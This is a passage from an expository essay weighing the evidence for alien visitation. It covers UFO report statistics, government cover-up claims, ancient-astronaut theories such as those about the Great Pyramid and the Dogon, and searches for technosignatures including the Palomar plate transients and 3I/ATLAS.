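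The factor of 1.04 applies to all the unexplained cases together. A defender may object that there are hundreds of them, and that small pieces of evidence add up. If each of 700 cases multiplied the odds of visitation by 1.04, together they would multiply them by about 800 billion. But multiplying case by case would be right only if each unexplained report were independent evidence of visitors. Given enough reports and the usual rate of failure to explain them, hundreds would remain unexplained even without visitors. The unexplained cases would be stronger evidence if they were much more numerous or much stranger than that rate predicts, but nobody knows the rate well enough to say whether they are.

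Deardorff's embargo would explain why the evidence for visitors is poor, but it also weakens that evidence. The better the visitors hide, the more a world with them looks like a world without them, and the closer the likelihood ratio gets to one.

### Does the unexplained share stay the same?

In an argument that Webb adopts, Sheaffer also says that the unexplained share of reports is about the same in busy years and quiet ones. Random misperception would produce this pattern, because more reports would bring proportionally more baffling mistakes. There is no reason why sightings of real alien craft would rise and fall with the number of mistakes, such as taking Venus for a spacecraft.

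Project Blue Book's yearly figures don't bear him out:

| Year | Reports | Unidentified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 210 | 27 | 12.9% |
| 1952 | 1,501 | 303 | 20.2% |
| 1957 | 1,006 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 1963 | 399 | 14 | 3.5% |
| 1966 | 1,112 | 32 | 2.9% |
| 1968 | 375 | 3 | 0.8% |

The busiest year, 1952, produced 43 percent of the unidentified cases in the whole archive. That could mean visitors came that year, but it could also reflect a change in how the Air Force handled reports at about the same time. In January 1953 a CIA panel recommended a campaign to debunk UFOs, and in later years Blue Book left far fewer cases open. From 1956 to 1967 the share left open stayed between 1.4 and 3.5 percent, which is closer to what Sheaffer describes.

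AARO's recent figures fit his argument even better. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024) set aside 21 of 757 reports for further analysis, and a year later the figure was nine of 319. Both come to 2.8 percent, although nine cases are too few to prove much. Over the longer run, the unexplained share seems to depend at least as much on the investigators as on anything in the sky, so it is weak evidence for either side.

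### What would move the odds

A piece of metal could be much stronger evidence than another thousand reports of lights. Most elements come in several isotopes, atoms of different weight, and their proportions vary little within the Solar System because it formed from one well-mixed cloud. Metal from another star system would probably have different proportions. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a sample is 10 percent likely to have turned up by now if visitors are here, and that the chance of error or fraud producing one that survives independent testing is 1 in 100,000. Such a find would then be 10,000 times as likely if visitors are here as if they are not, and it would raise a 1 percent chance of visitors to 99 percent.

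AARO sent Oak Ridge National Laboratory a layered metal specimen that enthusiasts had linked to a crashed UFO and credited with antigravity powers. The laboratory examined its elements and structure, and the results AARO published point to an earthly origin. An ordinary result can't rule out alien visitors in general, though. Tipler's probes would build their copies from local asteroids, so even a real alien machine might contain ordinary isotopes.

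Calibrated records from several sensors would also help, especially if the sensors were far apart. Two cameras a known distance apart can fix an object's position, and a series of positions gives its speed and acceleration. This removes the ambiguity that made "Go Fast" look fast. If independent radars and cameras all tracked an object making a turn that no aircraft could survive, their records would rule out a misperceived balloon. Investigators would then have a solid anomaly to explain, though it still might not be alien.

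### Fourteen million landings

Jacques Vallee, a computer scientist and veteran UFO researcher, thinks that UFOs are a real and unrecognized phenomenon, but not spacecraft. His first argument in *Five Arguments Against the Extraterrestrial Origin of Unidentified Flying Objects* (Vallee, 1990) is that there are far too many close encounters, in which witnesses describe something near them, for these to be landings by explorers.

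| Step | Multiply by | Landings |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained close encounters on record | | 5,000 |
| Only one in ten gets reported | 10 | 50,000 |
| Most records come from a few regions | 2 | 100,000 |
| Craft also land where nobody lives | 10 | 1 million |
| Most encounters happen at night, when few people are outdoors | 14 | 14 million |

That is about 960 landings a day over forty years, far more than explorers would seem to need. They could map Earth from orbit, learn about its cultures from radio and television, and collect samples in a few landings, as the two Viking craft did on Mars.

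The multipliers are rough, but even the original 5,000 landings is a lot for a survey. A defender can reply that most close encounters are mistakes and only a handful are real, but must then accept that thousands of people have reported close encounters with craft that weren't there, and find some way to identify the real ones. More landings would also give people more chances to pick up a piece of a craft, which makes it harder to explain why no laboratory has one.

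Vallee's other arguments concern what witnesses describe. The reported aliens have two arms, two legs and recognizable emotions, which is unlikely for creatures that evolved on another planet. Their medical experiments on abducted people are cruder than what a hospital could do. Similar reports go back centuries and change with the culture. People described vessels in the sky in the ninth century, airships in Jules Verne's time, rockets in 1946, and then spacecraft. The objects also seem to manipulate space and time. Vallee concludes that something stranger than space travel is going on. But we would also expect the aliens to look human and the reports to change with the culture if witnesses supplied much of the content themselves, as some European researchers believe.

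### Is somebody hiding the proof?

People who believe extraterrestrials are here usually explain the lack of physical evidence by saying that governments are hiding it. David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told Congress in 2023 that the US government possesses non-human craft and biological material. The government responded to such claims with AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024). AARO reviewed every government inquiry since 1945, searched classified archives and conducted dozens of interviews, according to the Pentagon statement in The Black Vault's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement*. It found no evidence of any confirmed sighting of extraterrestrial technology, according to Roll Call's *No evidence of extraterrestrial technology, report finds* (2024).

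The review did disclose one real proposal, a programme called "Kona Blue" that officials considered in the 2010s to look into reverse-engineering alien technology, as Universe Today's *Pentagon Report Rules Out UFO Cover-Up, But the Debate Goes On* describes. The programme never started. Somebody who heard about such a proposal second-hand could understandably come to believe that the technology existed.

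Grusch replies that AARO had no access to the programmes he meant, according to UAP Investigations' *AARO Historical Record Report Vol. 1*. AARO says the law entitles it to all UAP information at any level of classification. That doesn't settle the matter, because a legal right to information doesn't guarantee that anyone hands it over.

Officials have certainly misled the public about UFOs. Deardorff and colleagues cite documents in which Air Force intelligence privately considered as many as 5 percent of sightings unexplainable, while the Air Force publicly claimed that it could explain them all. But the same documents make it less likely that the military was secretly keeping alien wreckage. In 1952 some senior Air Force officers were seriously considering an "interplanetary" explanation, and the CIA was evaluating the Air Force's investigation. If the military had recovered a craft at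 Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947, as many people believe, these officials apparently hadn't heard about it. The secret could have been limited to a very small group, but so few people would have had trouble studying an alien spacecraft for eighty years.

Hiding visits would be much harder than hiding wreckage. France, Chile and Peru have all run official investigations, and airline pilots, amateur astronomers and private satellite companies watch the sky independently of the Pentagon. Anyone concealing visits would have to ensure that nothing crashed beyond their reach and that no instrument outside their control made a clear recording. This would be unnecessary if the visitors hid themselves well enough, but governments would then have little to conceal.

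Grusch's claim is testable as long as it concerns particular programmes, because Congress can demand the records, question the staff and inspect the sites. It stops being testable if believers explain every empty hangar by saying that somebody moved the craft, because they then expect a search to find exactly what a sceptic expects. No search could then provide evidence against alien visits, but official denials and missing files could no longer be evidence for them either.

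## Have past visitors left any trace on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System?

The case for paleocontact depends on legends, ancient objects and any traces that might survive in rocks or in space. A few scientists have tried to work out what good evidence would look like, while popular writers have mostly claimed that we already have it.

### How often might somebody have come?

In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1963) guessed that a technical civilization lasts ten million years on average, from which he estimated that the Galaxy has a million of them today. If each one launches a starship every year, an average star gets a visit every 100,000 years. Sagan expected explorers to return more often to planets with intelligent life, perhaps every 10,000 years. Earth might have had about 10,000 visits in its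 history, and quite possibly one since people learned to write. At one visit per 10,000 years, the chance of at least one in the last 5,000 years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the guess about how long civilizations last. Sagan also considered that civilizations might destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate between the stars, which would leave fewer than ten in the Galaxy. Ten civilizations, each launching one ship a year, would reach a given star about once every ten billion years, more than twice the age of Earth. He called his numbers poorly known and asked readers to be sceptical.

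He was also careful about legends. In one Romanian case, singers had turned a local tragedy into a myth with supernatural beings within forty years, while its heroine was still alive. A story from the Tlingit people of north-western North America was more encouraging. They met the French navigator La Pérouse in 1786, and a century later a chief told an anthropologist about the ships, describing them as immense black birds with white wings. In the story, a blind old warrior boarded one of them, worked out that its crew were men and traded with them. But historians already knew what the birds were from La Pérouse's own records, and they would have no such records for a spacecraft.

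Sagan thought an alien contact would be easiest to reconstruct if somebody wrote it down soon afterwards, if it greatly changed the society and if the visitors didn't disguise themselves. As evidence, he wanted a story to include a description of a non-human body, a clear purpose for the visit, or correct astronomy that the tellers could not have worked out for themselves. A story about a strange being who lives in the sky and works wonders isn't enough, because people also place their gods in places nobody can check.

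Sagan's best candidate was the Babylonian legend of Oannes, a creature, part fish and part man, who taught people writing and the arts. In a 1966 book with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, Sagan wrote that such stories deserve "much more critical studies", with alien contact as one possible explanation among many (quoted in Colavito, *New Book Claims Carl Sagan Was an Ancient Astronaut Theorist*). The legend is weak by Sagan's own standards because the fullest version comes from Berossus, a priest who wrote in the third century BC, thousands of years after the supposed events.

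### Von Däniken and the Great Pyramid

Erich von Däniken's *Chariots of the Gods?* (1968) starts from similar premises: older civilizations probably exist, some of them could have come here, and people who had never seen a machine would have taken the crew for gods. These premises are reasonable. Von Däniken then argues that the visitors did come, citing ancient texts that describe flying vehicles, ancient art that shows figures in what look like helmets, and ancient structures that seem beyond their builders' means. Webb gives him one paragraph and observes that he has never produced proof. But the monuments can be examined, and the Great Pyramid of Giza is one of his main examples.

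Von Däniken assumed that the builders of the Great Pyramid placed ten blocks a day, and calculated that the work would have taken more than six centuries. The pyramid has about 2.3 million blocks, and King Khufu reigned for roughly 25 years, so the builders needed to place about 250 a day. In 1991 the archaeologist Mark Lehner and the stonemason Roger Hopkins built a small pyramid for television, and their twelve quarrymen cut 186 blocks in 22 days. At that rate, about 360 quarrymen could supply 250 blocks a day. Khufu would have needed more because his men had copper tools and Lehner's had iron, but a kingdom could have supplied them.

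Archaeologists have also found much of the building operation itself:

- Most of the stone came from quarries a few hundred metres south of the pyramid, where the workers left cutting channels and half-detached blocks.
- Lehner's team has excavated a town nearby with bakeries, long buildings that may have been barracks, and the bones of large numbers of cattle, sheep and goats. It dates mostly from the next two pyramids at Giza. Workers' tombs lie close by, and some of the skeletons have damaged spines and healed fractures.
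- In 2013 Pierre Tallet's team found papyri at Wadi al-Jarf, on the Red Sea, that include the logbook of an official named Merer. He led about forty men who carried limestone by boat from the quarries at Tura to Giza, making two or three round trips every ten days, near the end of Khufu's reign.

Earlier pyramids show that the Egyptians learned by trial and error. Khufu's father changed the slope of the Bent Pyramid partway up, apparently because it was becoming unstable. Egyptologists still disagree about the ramps at Giza, so the method isn't fully known. But von Däniken's argument relied on the assumption that the Egyptians couldn't have done anything he couldn't explain, and that assumption fails once somebody finds the quarry and the delivery records. Even where no records survive, not knowing how the Egyptians did something isn't evidence that aliens supplied the technique.

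### The Dogon and Sirius

The Dogon of Mali seemed to meet Sagan's demand for astronomical knowledge that the tellers could not have worked out themselves. In 1950 the French anthropologists Marcel Griaule and Germaine Dieterlen reported that the Dogon knew of a very small, very heavy companion to Sirius with a fifty-year orbit. Such a star exists, but nobody can see it without a telescope. Robert Temple argued in *The Sirius Mystery* (1976) that amphibious visitors from the Sirius system had given the Dogon this knowledge.

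Western astronomers first saw the companion in 1862, and popular books were describing its enormous density by the 1920s. The Dogon could have heard of it from a European any time before Griaule asked. Griaule may even have been the source. The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek, who did long fieldwork among the Dogon, reported in 1991 that he could find nobody outside Griaule's circle of informants who knew about the companion. The informants disagreed about which star it was, but agreed that they had learned about it from Griaule. Griaule's daughter, also an anthropologist, rejected this account. Even if she is right, Temple still has to rule out every other European who might have passed on the information in the preceding decades.

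Many archaeologists object that ancient-astronaut books take credit away from the people who did the work, usually people outside Europe. European colonists had earlier done the same at Great Zimbabwe, attributing its stone walls to Phoenicians long after excavators had shown that Africans built them. An insulting claim can still be true, but the objection also points to a fault in the method. A writer who credits the Great Pyramid to visitors has to ignore its builders, who left tools, tombs and, in Merer's case, a diary.

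### Why so recently?

Hart had a different objection, which does not depend on what archaeologists find. Suppose extraterrestrials first came within the last 5,000 years, a period about 1/900,000 as long as Earth's history. If they could have come much earlier, something must have kept every civilization away until then. If they came as soon as they could, they developed starflight within 5,000 years of our own space age, or 1/400 of the two million years Hart allowed for crossing the Galaxy. He considered that an even more remarkable coincidence than two species reaching the space age within the same two million years.

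A visit 50 million years ago avoids the coincidence, but it leaves the old problem of why nobody has come and stayed since.

A defender can reply that visitors have been coming all along and that people recorded only the latest. On Sagan's figures we should expect this, and the coincidence disappears. But then all 10,000 expeditions must have gone home. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a lasting settlement, the chance that none of them did is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A shared rule against settling would make the visits less independent and the result less improbable, but that explanation is very similar to the zoo hypothesis.

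Alternatively, a probe may have arrived long ago and never left. If it has been watching Earth for a billion years, its arrival did not have to coincide with human history. This hypothesis is about what is in the Solar System now, and it has no particular connection to claims that ancient astronauts built the pyramids.

### What would last on Earth?

In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization that lived on Earth millions of years before us. They strongly doubt that there was one, but their answer applies equally to visitors who settled here and later died out or left. Cities cover less than 1 percent of Earth's surface today, and the oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old. Schmidt and Frank conclude that there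 is little chance of finding any objects more than about four million years old.

Chemical traces last longer. Our own industrial age will probably leave a layer a few centimetres thick in ocean sediment, with unusual carbon isotopes, a spike in metals and perhaps plastic. Most of these signs are ambiguous, since a natural warming 56 million years ago left a similar pattern. Ocean sediment older than about 170 million years also no longer exists.

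Webb suggests looking for plutonium. The isotope in most weapons has a half-life of 24,000 years and would be long gone, but plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.8 million years. If visitors had dumped some at the end of the age of dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, about 57 percent would remain. Supernovae make plutonium, as Schmidt and Frank point out, contrary to Webb's statement that it has no natural source, but so little reaches Earth that a large deposit would still need explaining. Webb also suggests looking for ancient quarries, which geological surveys could detect even under later rock, as they do buried meteor craters.

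A natural nuclear reactor once led to some speculation about an ancient civilization, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 1972 scientists found that uranium ore from Oklo in Gabon was short of uranium-235, like spent fuel from a reactor. Investigators then showed that the ore had sustained a natural chain reaction almost two billion years ago, when uranium still contained enough uranium-235 for one to start by itself. A much younger reactor would be harder to explain as natural.

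All of these traces come from large-scale industry. A crew that landed for a month, took samples and left would probably leave nothing detectable after a few million years. Schmidt and Frank warn against turning this into an argument for a lost civilization, since nobody should believe in one "merely because no other valid idea presents itself".

### How much of the Solar System have people searched?

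The Moon is a much better place to look. It has no wind, rain or drifting continents, and Webb estimates that anything more than a few metres across would stay visible for hundreds of millions of years. Sagan suggested in 1963 that visitors might keep a base there. Elsewhere the maps get much coarser, as figures that Vidal and colleagues collected show:

| Place | Finest detail on the maps |
|---|---|
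| Moon | 0.5 m |
| Mars | 1 m for 1% of the surface, 100 m for the whole |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Ceres, the best case in the asteroid belt | 410 m |
| Venus | 1 km |
| Moons of Uranus | 10 km |

On a map of Mars with 100-metre resolution, a football pitch would be a single dot. Even for the Moon, nobody has yet searched the whole set of photographs systematically, although computer programs have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site.

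Astronomers have also searched the Lagrangian points of the Earth and Moon, where a small object can keep its position relative to both, and found no probes. Webb adds that the pull of the other planets would slowly dislodge anything left there, so an old, dead probe should have drifted away. The asteroid belt offers raw materials and weak gravity, and is so large that a small machine could easily go unnoticed. Instruments that measure the polarization of reflected light could pick out bare metal, which is rare on natural objects.

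Vidal and colleagues call Hart's argument flawed because people have "barely searched". They are right about small probes, but that doesn't support von Däniken's claims, which concern places that archaeologists have excavated and studied for generations. Finding a dead probe in the asteroid belt would make an ancient landing on Earth more believable, but it wouldn't change the evidence that Merer's crew delivered limestone for the Great Pyramid.

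### Flashes before Sputnik

The most disputed recent search, led by the Stockholm astronomer Beatriz Villarroel, compares photographic plates taken at the Palomar Observatory in California between 1949 and 1958 with modern surveys. Her team checked 600 million objects for stars that had vanished and found none, but it did find points of light that appear on one plate and never again. *Storm-Driven Suppression and Post-Storm Enhancement of Photographic Plate Transient Detections* (2026), which proposes electrically charged dust as a possible factor, puts the number of these points in the catalogue at 107,875. All of the catalogued images date from before October 1957, when Sputnik became the first artificial satellite.

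Nine of the points appear together on a plate from 12 April 1950 but not on plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Nine distant stars are unlikely to vanish together, so the points are either something near Earth or flaws in the photograph. *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (Watters, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Hambly and Blair, who counted about 8,000 probably spurious objects on that one plate, including the nine. If these were spread evenly, an area the size of the one containing the nine would have about six, so nine is not remarkable. Hambly and Blair also found that the spurious images were sharper than those of stars. Villarroel's team answers that a brief flash should look sharper than a star the telescope followed for fifty minutes.

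The team's best argument relies on Earth's shadow. A shiny object in orbit can't reflect sunlight while it is in the shadow, but a speck of dust on a plate should appear there as often as anywhere else. In *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026) report about 30 percent fewer detections than expected in the shadow at an altitude of about 42,000 kilometres. They put the significance of this deficit at 7.6 standard deviations, which is far beyond chance if their assumptions are right. They accept that up to two thirds of the catalogue may be false, but argue that random flaws wouldn't be less common in the shadow.

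Watters and colleagues, two of whom belong to a group that studies UAP, found no deficit in a smaller catalogue that the same project had filtered more strictly. Villarroel and colleagues reasonably replied that this catalogue was too small to reveal one. With only 4,866 objects, even a real deficit of the reported size would come out at about 7.6 × √(4,866/107,875) = 1.6 standard deviations.

A more serious objection is that the flaws are not random. The shadow test assumes that the points are spread evenly, but in June 2026 Watters and colleagues revised their paper, now accepted by a peer-reviewed journal, to show that in the catalogues they examined the points become denser towards the edges of plates and form clusters and empty strips. Once they allowed for this, the deficit was no longer statistically significant. The catalogue comes from fewer than a thousand plates, and if the few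 that covered the shadow had fewer flaws than usual, the result could look like missing satellites. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) reports 0.45 percent of the flashes in shadow against an expected 1.4 percent, a much larger deficit than Villarroel's 30 percent. That difference is a reason to worry about how anybody calculates the expected number.

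The dispute continues. In October, Busko (2026) reported in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* that the images show coma, a distortion that a telescope gives to points of light away from the centre of its view. A flaw in the emulsion wouldn't naturally have coma, so this is good evidence that at least some of the light came through the telescope, though stray images of ordinary stars would show it too. Busko leaves the source of the light open. Photographs of the same flash from two observatories far apart would allow its distance to be calculated, and would be more useful than another analysis of the Palomar plates.

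### 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025 a survey telescope discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who had earlier proposed that the first one, 'Oumuamua, might be an alien light sail, suggested that 3I/ATLAS might also be alien technology. One of his reasons was that its path lies within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, although it goes round the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. He put the chance of that at 0.2 percent. The figure is right if paths are tilted at random, since about 0.4 percent of them would lie that close to the plane and half of those would run against the planets. But Loeb chose this feature after seeing the orbit, and many other features of the object could have turned out to be odd.

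Telescopes soon showed that 3I/ATLAS was behaving as an active comet, and *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) concludes that the observations strongly support that identification. Radio astronomers still searched it for artificial signals. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) used the Allen Telescope Array in California for *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, and *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a search with China's giant dish. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for transmissions between 1 and 12 gigahertz on 18 December 2025, the day before the object came closest to Earth. It found none down to a power of 100 milliwatts, less than a mobile phone can put out. A dead craft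 would not transmit either, so the comet's activity is better evidence that it is natural than the lack of signals.
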